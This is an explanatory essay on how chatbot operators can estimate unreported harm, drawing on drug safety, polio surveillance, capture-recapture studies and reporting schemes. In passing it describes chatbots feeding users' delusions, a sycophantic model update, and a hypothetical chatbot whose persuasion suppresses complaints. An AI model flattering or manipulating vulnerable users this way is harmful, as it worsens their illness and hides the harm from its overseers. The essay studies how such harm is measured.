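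Misreading small trials can lead to avoidable deaths. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack, of which only five found a statistically significant effect. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognize this because most of the individual results looked negative. When someone says there is no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland advise first asking whether there is any information at all.

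Philosophers who analyse evidence using probability reply that the slogan, taken literally, is usually false. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If tracks are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then finding no tracks makes a visit at least slightly less likely. Elliott Sober had already used probabilities to analyse what missing fossils show about evolution. Few dead animals leave a fossil that anybody finds, so a gap in the record is only weak evidence that an intermediate species never existed.

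Stephens's argument holds only if somebody has looked for the tracks and the tracks can survive. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the absence of tracks is no evidence about bears. Here, that means r is 0. Stephens also agrees with the slogan in a case closer to this subject, where nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects. The lack of evidence for them then gives no reason to think the drug is safe.

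The two sides therefore disagree less than the slogan suggests. Stephens is right that silence is some evidence of safety if the channel has any chance of working. But he notes that his argument doesn't establish how far silence should change anyone's mind. In the example, an r of 0.005 gave a ratio of 1.2 to 1, and a board that took this as confirmation of safety would be making the mistake that Altman and Bland warned about.

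Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic view for a different reason. He takes it to mean that absence counts as evidence when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have that expectation, yet they regularly argue from absence. Brewer thinks these arguments are worth making because they let researchers investigate related assumptions. When expectations are low, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so his objection doesn't affect the calculations here. His suggestion is still useful to a safety team, because an empty inbox is a good reason to test whether harmed users would have written.

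*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the example of a staff picnic whose organiser says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, Smith's silence is no evidence of whether he's coming, but if everyone else has replied, he probably is. In one of the paper's experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated how convincing various arguments were from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.6 and those from unreliable sources 3.2, while it made little difference whether the evidence was positive or negative. The arguments weren't about complaints, but the result suggests that a board might discount "no complaints" sensibly if someone told it how reliable the complaints channel was.

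### When silence is strong evidence

Zero complaints can be strong evidence of safety when N·r is large. Ruling out a harm rate of 20 in 100,000 at the 95% level requires an N·r of at least 15,000. That means an r of at least 7.5% with 200,000 users, or at least 3 million users if r is 0.5%.

An r of several per cent is plausible mainly for harms that people recognise, such as the chatbot sending private messages to a user's employer. If r for that harm were 11%, the share who complained in writing in the Norwegian survey, zero complaints from 200,000 users would put the upper limit on the number harmed at 27. Zero complaints would also be about 65 times as likely if the harm affected 1 user in 100,000 as if it affected 20 in 100,000. A year without complaints could therefore be good evidence that the chatbot doesn't leak messages but poor evidence that it doesn't feed delusions.

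The operator also needs proof that the channel carries cases of the relevant kind. Polio surveillance gets this proof by tracking acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness in a child's limbs that polio and other conditions can cause. According to *Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, a country in a region certified free of polio should find at least one case a year from other causes per 100,000 children under 15, and countries elsewhere should find at least two. A country that meets its target has shown that paralysed children reach its records, so finding no polio among them is some evidence that polio is absent. If a country reports no polio and hardly any other paralysis, it is probably failing to find the cases.

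Even good surveillance can take years to show that a disease is rare or gone. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* found that a single month of surveillance in Australia had little chance of detecting poliovirus. It would take about four years without a case to be 95% certain that fewer than 1 person in 100,000 was infected, if all ages were equally at risk. An earlier model, which the global eradication programme used to set its first criteria, had found that three years without a case were enough for 95% confidence that polio had gone from a population. But *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity* points out that this model assumed every paralysed patient would be reported, which amounts to setting r at 1 for paralysis.

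A country can meet national surveillance targets even when surveillance doesn't reach some groups, much as a complaints channel can miss users in psychosis. Nigeria in 2016 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2017 reported polio cases and met the national targets, yet both had serious difficulty reaching parts of their populations.

A chatbot company could use complaints about harm the chatbot didn't cause as its version of the paralysis test. Among 200,000 people in distress, some will get worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and a few of them will probably blame it anyway. If the company receives several such complaints from users with psychosis or their families, and careful investigation finds other causes, it has learned that complaints of this kind can reach it. Having no confirmed cases is then better evidence of safety than having received no complaints at all.

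## Estimate unreported harm from the reports that exist

Suppose users of the support chatbot and their families submit 30 reports of worsening delusions in a year, and investigators find the chatbot contributed to all 30. Those reports could come from 600 harms with a reporting probability of 5%, or from 30,000 with a reporting probability of 0.1%. Investigators can't tell which from the count alone, because it reflects only the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability.

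Even with ten times as many users and 300 reports, the company would have a more precise estimate of the product of the two factors but no better estimate of either one. Statisticians call this an identification problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) describes the two usual remedies: finding some data that under-reporting doesn't affect, or using outside knowledge about the factors' likely values.

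The easiest way to estimate unreported harm is to assume a range for the reporting probability, such as the 0.1% to 5% suggested earlier for delusions, but the estimate then depends heavily on that range. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which corrected tuberculosis counts in Brazil, acknowledges that a different starting assumption about the average reporting rate would probably have changed the corrected counts.

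Assuming complete ignorance doesn't produce a useful estimate either. If an analyst treats every reporting probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and uses a standard "know-nothing" assumption about the number of incidents, the expected number of incidents is infinite. This is because the counts can't rule out a reporting probability close to zero, which is compatible with almost any amount of harm.

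### Check known harms against the log

The drug and hospital studies described earlier relied on validation samples, which are sets of harms found without using the reports. A company can use such a sample to estimate total harm from its own report count. Suppose several hospitals identify 60 patients whose delusions the support chatbot made worse, and the company finds that six of these cases are among its 30 reports. The estimated reporting probability is 6/60, or 10%, so the company would estimate about 300 harms in total.

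With only 60 patients, the 95% interval for the reporting probability runs from about 4% to 21%. Dividing the 30 reports by each end gives a range of roughly 150 to 800 harms, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of reports. The range is lopsided because small changes in a low reporting probability change the estimate a lot. If none of the 60 patients had reported, the rule of three would put the reporting probability below about 5%. The company could then say only that there were probably at least 600 harms, with no upper limit.

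A team can also measure the harm rate closely in a small group and apply it to everyone else. *Trust but verify* did this for a male circumcision programme in Zimbabwe. Researchers observed complication rates at six sites, then applied them to three years of procedures at the same sites. They estimated that the sites might have missed 3,431 complications, with a 95% interval from 1,483 to 8,070. Using one average rate for all six sites gave 3,032, with a narrower interval of 2,044 to 4,419, but this assumes that every site had the same complication rate. The researchers had also compared each site's forms for a three-month period and found that they all matched at only one site, where they recorded no complications.

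A validation sample gives a misleading estimate when the known harms differ from the rest. The hospital patients in the example were ill enough to be admitted, and their doctors asked about chatbots. If those doctors also encouraged them to complain, the 10% complaint rate is too high for people who never saw a doctor, so the estimate of 300 is too low.

A reporting probability for one harm may also be wrong for another, even if both are serious. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes 80 patients who had anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, after taking medicines other than antimicrobials. Hospital staff had reported 47.5% of these cases, compared with the 4% of toxic epidermal necrolysis cases reported in Canada.

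### Compare two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that in another year the chatbot company has a list of 60 harmed users, a support group has a list of 40, and eight people are on both. The company's list therefore contains 8 of the support group's 40 cases, or 20%. If being on one list makes no difference to the chance of being on the other, the company's list should also contain about 20% of all cases. Since it has 60 names, there should be about 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 cases in total. In general,

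**estimated total ≈ (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both**

This formula tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, and it fails altogether when the overlap is zero. Researchers therefore often use Chapman's version, which *Propensity score weighting for addressing under-reporting in mortality surveillance* used to check death records in China:

**estimated total = (A + 1)(B + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1**

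For the two lists, this gives 61 × 41 ÷ 9 − 1, or about 277. The lists contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 different people, so an estimated 185 more are on neither. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 140 to 420, because the estimate depends on only eight matches. If a clerk misses two of them, perhaps because a mother complained under her own name, the estimate rises to 356.

The method can work well when the harm is sudden and medical records exist. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) compared the American database of suspected vaccine reactions with cases from two separate studies of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage, in infants who had received a rotavirus vaccine. It matched infants by birth date, sex, state, and dates of vaccination and diagnosis. It found 84 cases, of which 35 matched, and estimated the database had received 47% of all cases. Reporting can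 be much less complete for other conditions. In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, a cohort that researchers assessed directly contained 75% of the estimated cases, while the national database of spontaneous reports contained 6.1%.

#### When publicity creates the overlap

The two lists must be independent, but publicity can easily make them dependent. Suppose a television programme about chatbot delusions gives the addresses of both the company and the support group, and many viewers write to both. If the lists still have 60 and 40 names but now share 20, Chapman's formula gives 118 instead of 277, although no fewer people were harmed. An overlap this large would suggest that independent lists had caught most of the cases, but here it arose because the programme led the same people to report twice.

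*Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* gives the same warning about disease registers, where lists that tend to include the same people produce an underestimate. The estimate is too high when people on one list are less likely to appear on the other. For example, if users who complain to the company see no need to contact the support group as well, the overlap may fall to four, which raises the estimate to 499.

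Differences between users also create overlap, even if neither list influences the other. Imagine 500 harmed users, of whom 100 are confident complainers with a 50% chance of being on each list. The other 400 have a 2.5% chance of being on each. Each list would have about 60 names, and about 25 people would be on both, almost all of them confident complainers. Chapman's formula would give an estimate of about 140 harmed users instead of 500.

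Capture–recapture can estimate only the cases that had some chance of being recorded, and many of the most vulnerable users may have had none. If another 1,000 users are too ill to contact anyone and have no relative who knows about the chatbot, the lists and their overlap stay the same, and so does the estimate.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared 70,063 injuries in Sweden's official register, to which employers must report, with 44,075 in the records of an insurer that takes reports directly from workers. Both lists included 31,189 of these injuries. The study estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in precarious jobs were on neither list, compared with 15.0% for workers in secure jobs. Among injuries that led to a hospital stay, only 3.4% were on neither list.

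These figures leave out the self-employed and workers at companies with fewer than ten employees, because the insurer's list didn't cover them properly. They also leave out injuries that build up over time. An injured worker who files with the insurer may also be told to notify the employer, which would make the estimates too low. So the study is probably right that insecure workers' injuries go unreported more often, but it provides no information about workers who were outside the system altogether.

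#### Using more than two lists

With three or more lists, researchers can estimate some of the dependence between them. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* used three sources and a model that allowed for extra overlap between each pair. Researchers still have to make an assumption about the people on none of the lists, because those people don't appear in the data.

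*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates unrecorded deaths using reports from international organisations, governments, charities and the media. The main database recorded 25,712 deaths in 1,562 incidents between 2014 and 2025. The model allowed for news outlets repeating official announcements and for deadlier incidents being more likely to be reported. It estimated the true number of deaths at between 31,922 and 41,413. Small incidents were the most likely to be missing. Chatbot harms may go unreported for the same reason, since most involve one person at a time.

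All four lists came from the sources that the database's staff noted for each incident, and the staff could have left out a source that covered it. Zens and Sigman therefore describe their result as an estimate of what the database missed.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor would make a poor pair for this kind of estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that incident databases rely on media coverage, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that these two draw on many of the same sources. A large overlap would mainly show that both had picked up the same news stories. A hospital's records and a company's complaints log would be a better pair, since people end up in them by different routes.

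### Use repeated reports of the same problem

City governments that rely on residents to report fallen trees have a similar problem. If one neighbourhood reports fewer of them, it may have fewer fallen trees or residents who are less inclined to call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a city can't tell these explanations apart from the number of reported incidents alone, but show that it can by using repeated reports about the same incident.

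The first report tells the city that a tree has fallen. The researchers then count any further reports until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends. If people report independently and at a steady rate,

**reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time watched after the first report**

Suppose the city watches three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receives six more calls in total. That is six calls in 60 days, or 0.1 a day per tree, so the first report of a fallen tree takes an average of ten days to arrive. If trees like these usually lie in the road for 20 days, the chance that nobody ever reports one is exp(−0.1 × 20), or about 14%.

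The first report of a tree can't count towards the reporting rate, because a tree enters the data only when someone reports it. Every tree in the data therefore has a first report, however slow its neighbourhood is to call.

#### What the method found in New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues started with 223,416 requests about street trees that the public sent to New York City's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. After grouping duplicates and removing unsuitable records, they analysed 81,638 incidents. Their model estimated how long a typical problem had existed before anyone reported it:

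| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, such as a dangerous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The gaps between smaller areas were even wider, with some neighbourhoods reporting incidents three times as fast as others. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, even for incidents of similar severity. Areas with more reported incidents per tree did not report faster, and if anything reported slightly more slowly, so a simple count would have misled the city about which areas were under-reporting.

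The Chicago analysis covered more than 900,000 requests about roads and water. Residents reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting speed again varied a great deal between neighbourhoods. As in New York, reporting was faster in denser areas and slower in areas with more Black residents, but some other social patterns differed.

The researchers checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The department received 15,266 requests in one day, compared with about 200 normally. Because the researchers knew roughly when the trees had fallen, they could measure the real delays. Predicted and real delays had a correlation of 0.88 when averaged within 30 groups of incidents, but only 0.20 for individual incidents, so the method is much better at comparing groups than at estimating how long one tree has been down.

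#### Whether it can work for private harms

Liu and colleagues say that their method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. Many strangers may walk past a fallen tree, but perhaps only a user and her parents know that a chatbot is feeding her delusions, and they talk to each other. If her mother has already complained, her father has little reason to complain too.

Applying the formula anyway would produce a precise but meaningless estimate. Suppose the company follows each of its 30 reported cases for 100 days and receives one repeat report, or one in 3,000 days. If the harm usually lasts 60 days, the formula implies that people report about 2% of cases and that there were about 1,500 cases in total. If ten families sent a second report, the formula would give about 170 cases. The estimate would depend on whether parents tend to write separately or together.

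Even for street trees, the main model treats about two-thirds of incidents as unable to draw a second report, for instance because an inspector had put a notice on the tree. For most private harms, that share would presumably be close to 100%.

The method could still help with a fault that many users encounter separately. If the support chatbot gives everyone in one region an outdated number for a crisis line, each user who tries it has a separate chance to report the fault. Repeat reports would then show how quickly users report such faults, but not how many users the fault had harmed.

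### Borrow information from similar places

If people report flooding on every street around yours but not on yours, your street has probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) applies this idea to New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021. Its model gives each of the city's 2,221 census tracts a hidden state, flooded or not, and makes a tract more likely to be flooded if its neighbours are. The chance that a flooded tract sends a report depends on the size and characteristics of its population. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen.

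Researchers fitted a model to the first few hours of flood reports, when 177 census tracts had reported flooding, and used it to predict which tracts would report later. Given one tract that later reported and one that didn't, the model ranked the one that reported as more likely to do so 68% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for two simpler methods. Combining results from three storms, the researchers estimated that the average reporting rate was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents.

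Agostini and colleagues had no independent record of the flooding, so they could check their model's predictions only against later reports. A second version of the model, which assumed that every tract was equally likely to report a flood, predicted those reports about as well. The predictions therefore provide little evidence about which groups under-report. The model's conclusions about those groups depend mostly on its assumption that neighboring tracts tend to flood together.

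A chatbot company would need to know that a harm clusters in a similar way. Suppose it releases a new version in eight countries on the same day, and users in seven of them soon report that the chatbot encourages them to stop their medication. If the eighth country has the same version but no complaint form in its language, the lack of reports probably means that users there can't report the problem. But if delusions depend on each user's history and months of private conversation, reports from some users are little help in estimating harm to others.

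### Compare products by their reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they can't calculate a harm rate even if they know the reporting probability. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that they look for disproportionality instead, meaning that a drug has more reports of a particular reaction than its other reports would lead them to expect. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which uses four counts. Here is an invented example for chatbots:

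| | Reports of delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 70 |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 450 |

The odds that a report is about delusions are 30 to 70 for chatbot A and 50 to 450 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.9, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 6.5. Delusions therefore make up a much larger share of the reports about A than of those about the others, which is a signal worth investigating.

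#### Which kinds of under-reporting cancel out

Some kinds of under-reporting don't affect the ratio. If A's users are half as likely as other people to report anything, both numbers in A's row are halved and the ratio stays at 3.9. If users of every chatbot are a tenth as likely to report delusions as other harms, both numbers in the delusions column shrink by the same factor and the ratio is again unchanged.

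The ratio does change if people under-report one harm from one product. Suppose chatbot A is unusually good at persuading users that their delusions are true, so 80% of the delusion reports it would otherwise receive never arrive. Its 30 delusion reports fall to 6, and the odds ratio falls to 0.8. Chatbot A now looks slightly safer than its competitors because the behaviour that makes it dangerous also suppresses reports.

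van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, derive this result in general and give a real example of the exception. Patients and doctors rarely report hair loss from chemotherapy, because they expect it and the treatment matters more. They report it relatively often for terbinafine, a drug that many people take for an unsightly nail infection. Comparing these drugs by their reports would make terbinafine look worse for hair than it is.

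Publicity can have the same effect. If newspapers report that one chatbot causes delusions, people may report delusions from that chatbot more often without reporting anything else more often. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias, and an odds ratio can't remove it.

The illness a product is meant to help with can also distort the ratio. In Dutch reports on patients over 50, van der Heijden and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.58 between diuretics and signs of heart failure. But doctors prescribe diuretics for heart failure, so some reports may describe the illness, or a drug that wasn't working well enough. A chatbot for people in distress would have the same problem with reports of distress.

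Odds ratios also measure only how a product's reports are distributed across types of harm. If chatbot A caused ten times as much of every harm as its competitors, all its counts would rise together and the ratio would be 1. Odds ratios need many reports, too. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and severe muscle breakdown, recognised a signal only if a drug had more than 100 reports of the condition. A product with no reports of a harm cannot produce such a signal.

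### Follow the trend

An operator that can't estimate the amount of harm may still be able to tell whether it is growing by comparing reports from two years. As in the comparison of surgeons, a low reporting probability doesn't distort the result if it is the same in both years. But if it rises from 1% to 2%, reports double even if the amount of harm stays the same.

Mengesha and colleagues built their framework around such comparisons. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates how much the harm and the exposure changed between two periods. If exposure grew faster than harm, the harm per exposure fell, and the trend is called "Mitigating". If both exposure and harm per exposure rose, the trend is "Escalating". The framework has two more categories for cases where exposure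 falls, and the analyst can also conclude that the data aren't good enough to choose a category.

For their case study of chatbots and self-harm, the team first estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicidal thoughts or self-harm each week, using OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. Then they multiplied by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

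| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Poorly handled conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share poorly handled | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

(The last calculation appears upside down in the paper, as 3/1.7, but the answer given is roughly right.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence.

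#### Whether the biases stayed the same

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even poor data can reveal a trend, because biases that stay the same from one period to the next cancel out. That is correct, but there are good reasons to doubt that the biases stayed the same in this case study.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of poor responses. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests, and the estimates of user numbers affect it only by giving some months more weight than others. If OpenAI chose the difficult conversations in those tests partly because older models handled them badly, the tests would make the older models look worse than they were in ordinary use, and so exaggerate the improvement.

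The 0.15% comes from October 2025, but the team applied it to both years. If people were more likely to discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot in 2024, when there were fewer users, the 2024 totals are too low. If the 2024 rate was 0.25%, there would have been 4 million poorly handled conversations that year, the same as in 2025, and total harm would not have risen. The share handled poorly would still have fallen, because a different rate changes the harm and the exposure by the same proportion.

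The team also assumed that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so by the end this assumption applied to about 40% of users. If the other chatbots had that share throughout 2025 and hadn't improved at all, about 44% of conversations (about 5.3 million) would have gone badly that year instead of 33%. That would still be an improvement on 60%.

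So the conclusion that chatbots handled these conversations better in 2025 is fairly robust, provided that newer models also do better outside the tests. The size of the improvement and the rise in the total are much less certain.

Recorded cases don't settle whether there was an improvement. The individual cases in the OECD's monitor rose from one to three, exactly in proportion to exposure, which would suggest no improvement. For that to be consistent with the case study, the chance of a case being recorded would have had to rise by about 80%. Growing press interest could easily have caused such a rise, but with numbers this small, the mismatch could also be due to luck.

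Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure their uncertainty by running a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The trend was Mitigating in 58.6% of runs, Escalating in 9.8% and unclassifiable in the rest. However, the simulation varied harm and exposure independently, and an error in the number of users would affect both, so the 58.6% is not a reliable probability that chatbots became safer.

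Annual totals can also hide a short episode. Mengesha and colleagues note that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a week in April 2025, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 would show nothing unusual even if that week had been very harmful.

A company tracking its own complaints can avoid some of these problems by keeping the complaint form, the definition of harm and the review process the same in both periods. But it can't stop press coverage or users' ability to recognise harm from changing, and if either does, the company needs a new estimate of the reporting probability before it can interpret the trend.

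### Choosing a method

A validation sample is usually the best choice for a private harm such as a worsening delusion. Capture–recapture is also worth trying if two organisations hold separate lists and can lawfully match them. The other methods suit narrower questions.

| Method | What it needs besides the count | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed range | A plausible range for the reporting probability | The range largely determines the answer |
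| Validation sample | Harms found without using the reports | The known harms are more likely, or less likely, to be reported than the rest |
| Capture–recapture | Two or more lists with cases that can be matched | Publicity inflates the overlap, and some people can't appear on any list |
| Duplicate reports | Several independent witnesses to each problem, and dated reports | Private harms have few witnesses, and they talk to each other |
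| Similar places | A harm that clusters in a known way | The harm doesn't cluster, or clusters differently |
| Reporting odds ratio | Reports of other harms and about other products | People under-report or over-report one harm from one product |
| Trend | Exposure in both periods, and a stable reporting probability | Publicity, a new form or a new model changes who reports |

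## Ask users, families and clinicians

An operator can raise the reporting probability by making reports easier to send, and can ask people about harm before they think of complaining. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, explored both ideas for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs Britain's Yellow Card scheme. They talked with 200 people: 131 adults (nearly all with a diagnosed or self-reported mental health condition), 39 teenagers, and 30 professionals such as GPs, therapists and social workers.

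Most of the adults said that if a mental health app harmed them, they would stop using it and probably delete it. They didn't know how they would report the harm, doubted that a report would change anything, and expected reporting to be hard while they were unwell. These answers are predictions and preferences, and nobody has tested whether the channel they asked for would bring in more reports. But the answers are a reasonable guide to what discourages people from reporting.

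### Who may report, and when

Relatives need a way to report harm without an account, because they can notice harm that the user doesn't recognise. The participants wanted families and clinicians to be able to report for people with serious conditions, but expected them to get the user's consent. Requiring consent would exclude some of the worst cases, since a man who believes a chatbot has given him a secret mission is unlikely to agree that it has made him ill. A company can accept a report from his mother and still protect much of his privacy by not telling her anything about his conversations, or even confirming that he is a user.

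Clinicians can report a problem only if they know the patient has been using a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that anyone assessing new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour should ask about chatbots as routinely as about drugs. It proposes asking which products the patient uses, for how long and how late at night, whether the patient thinks the chatbot is conscious, and whether it has influenced important decisions. The clinician would also ask to read the transcripts.

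Few of the professionals in the British research had thought about this. One GP said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems." Most would take a concern to colleagues or managers, and many thought that would be enough. A clinic could therefore stop recommending an app without the developer learning why.

The participants also wanted an app to explain possible harms at sign-up, ask now and then how things were going, and ask again when someone cancelled or uninstalled it. They preferred to have one place to report both good and bad experiences. A user who gave the lowest score would then see a question about harm, followed by a link to the Yellow Card scheme.

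That design would miss a user who loves the conversations that are harming her, so the company should also ask a random sample of satisfied users the question about harm.

### Anonymous or confidential

An anonymous report protects the sender, but the company can't ask what happened next or offer help. With a confidential report, someone knows the sender's identity and promises not to share it. The best-known confidential reporting system is in aviation.

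In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

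Pilots, controllers and mechanics put their contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts can phone them with questions, then send the strip back and remove identifying details from the record. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. A pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

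A chatbot company could copy the strip by giving contact details only to the people who do the follow-up, and deleting them afterwards. But pilots' training helps them recognise a near miss, and the protection from penalties gives them a selfish reason to report. A distressed user usually has neither the training nor the incentive. A company also can't promise that a court will never see a complaint, which matters to a mother worried about a custody case.

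### Effort, fear and feedback

Participants in the British research expected to have to search for a developer's contact details and then supply screenshots as evidence. A chatbot company often already has the conversation, so it can let the user attach it with one tap and make every other field optional. Some participants would also want a telephone line.

The form has to let people report harm that develops slowly. As an example of what someone might report, Dai and colleagues describe a model telling the sender's partner over two weeks that they were a "chosen one". A button beneath each reply can't capture that pattern, because it spans many replies.

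The company needs to explicitly address the fear that complaining could mean losing the service. One participant said that users of a free app don't feel entitled to complain, and there was some concern that negative reports could get an app removed from the stores, which would hurt people who benefit from it. The company can promise on the form that it will never close or restrict someone's account because they complained. It then has to make sure that a complaint mentioning suicidal thoughts doesn't trigger an automatic suspension.

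A person should reply to complaints, because a complaint may be the first time a user has told anyone how bad things are. The participants thought that trying and failing to complain could leave a user worse off than doing nothing. Some wanted a helpline like those for gambling and drinking, where one call could get the caller support and record the harm.

People who send a report also want to know what happened to it. When the researchers showed people the Yellow Card website, almost everyone was impressed, but one said, "It's like a black box. What happens next? Do they reply?" Humphreys and colleagues compare filing a Yellow Card to giving blood, because the sender gets no treatment or compensation. A company can at least tell the sender what it found and what it changed.

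### What has raised reporting in medicine

Researchers have tested few ways of getting patients to report, but there are trials with professionals. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, a Cochrane review, found 15 studies with about 62,000 participants, all in large hospitals in high-income countries. The most promising approach combined a teaching session with a reminder card and a copy of the report form:

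| Type of report | Reports compared with usual practice | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drug reactions | 3.0 times as many | 1.5–5.9 | 5 |
| Serious reactions | 3.3 times | 1.5–7.2 | 5 |
| Reactions the drug very probably caused | 2.5 times | 1.1–5.6 | 5 |
| Unexpected reactions | 4.7 times | 1.8–12.8 | 4 |
| Reactions to new drugs | 8.7 times | 3.4–22.1 | 2 |

The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty, meaning that the true effects could be substantially different. In one study, hospitals added questions about drug reactions to the standard discharge form that doctors complete. Reports roughly doubled (2.1 times as many, interval 1.1 to 3.8), but this evidence was also low-certainty.

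Shalviri and colleagues could not say whether any of the other measures worked, because the evidence was of very low certainty. These measures included informational emails, a link to the report form in patients' electronic records, and a redesigned web-based reporting system, which are probably the first things a software company would try. They also included financial incentives, which the studies had tested only in combination with other measures.

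No study counted false reports, so they could account for some of the increase. They can't account for all of it if the number of well-supported reports also rose about two and a half times. But reporting starts so low that even a threefold increase has a limited effect. Tripling the 6% median reporting rate from drug safety gives 18%, which still leaves more than four-fifths of reactions unreported.

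For a chatbot company, the closest equivalent would be to visit psychiatric wards and crisis teams, explain what chatbot-related harm can look like, and leave a card with the reporting address. The effects of training fade, so the company would have to repeat the visits.

### Turning reports into an evaluation

A company that gets more reports can still waste them by settling each one separately. Dai and colleagues propose a scheme they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it, and whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to describe in detail how the system behaves. Certain findings then lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version of the model.

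The developer can run such a scheme itself. It knows when it released each update and can fix the product, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. An organisation that uses the product can run one too. For example, a hospital might run one for software that writes up doctors' appointments. It can't repair the software, but it can change how staff use it and put pressure on the supplier. A regulator or charity would be more independent but would know little beyond what people reported, and charities' projects often close when the grant runs out.

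Incident databases cover AI systems of every kind, so their totals are weak evidence of how one chatbot behaves. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, usually deal with each flaw separately, while Dai and colleagues want to find patterns across many people's experiences. They knew of no public scheme like the one they describe in mainstream use for AI as of June 2026.

Two American systems show the difference that aggregating reports makes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from them. By contrast, officials continually search the national database of suspected vaccine reactions for unusually frequent events. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, or inflammation of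 the heart, after Covid vaccination, and later analysis of the database helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by age and sex from the start could have confirmed this sooner.

Combining reports can't make up for users who never send one. People can also flood a reporting scheme with hostile or frivolous reports, as they do with online reviews. Dai and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how much reporting rates could plausibly differ between groups, or checking a subset of the reports against other information.

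### Extending the Yellow Card

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Britain's national Yellow Card scheme to record mental health harm related to AI. Psychiatrists disagree about whether "AI psychosis" is a distinct illness, but a regulator could start collecting reports before they settle the question, just as the scheme already records suspicions about drugs.

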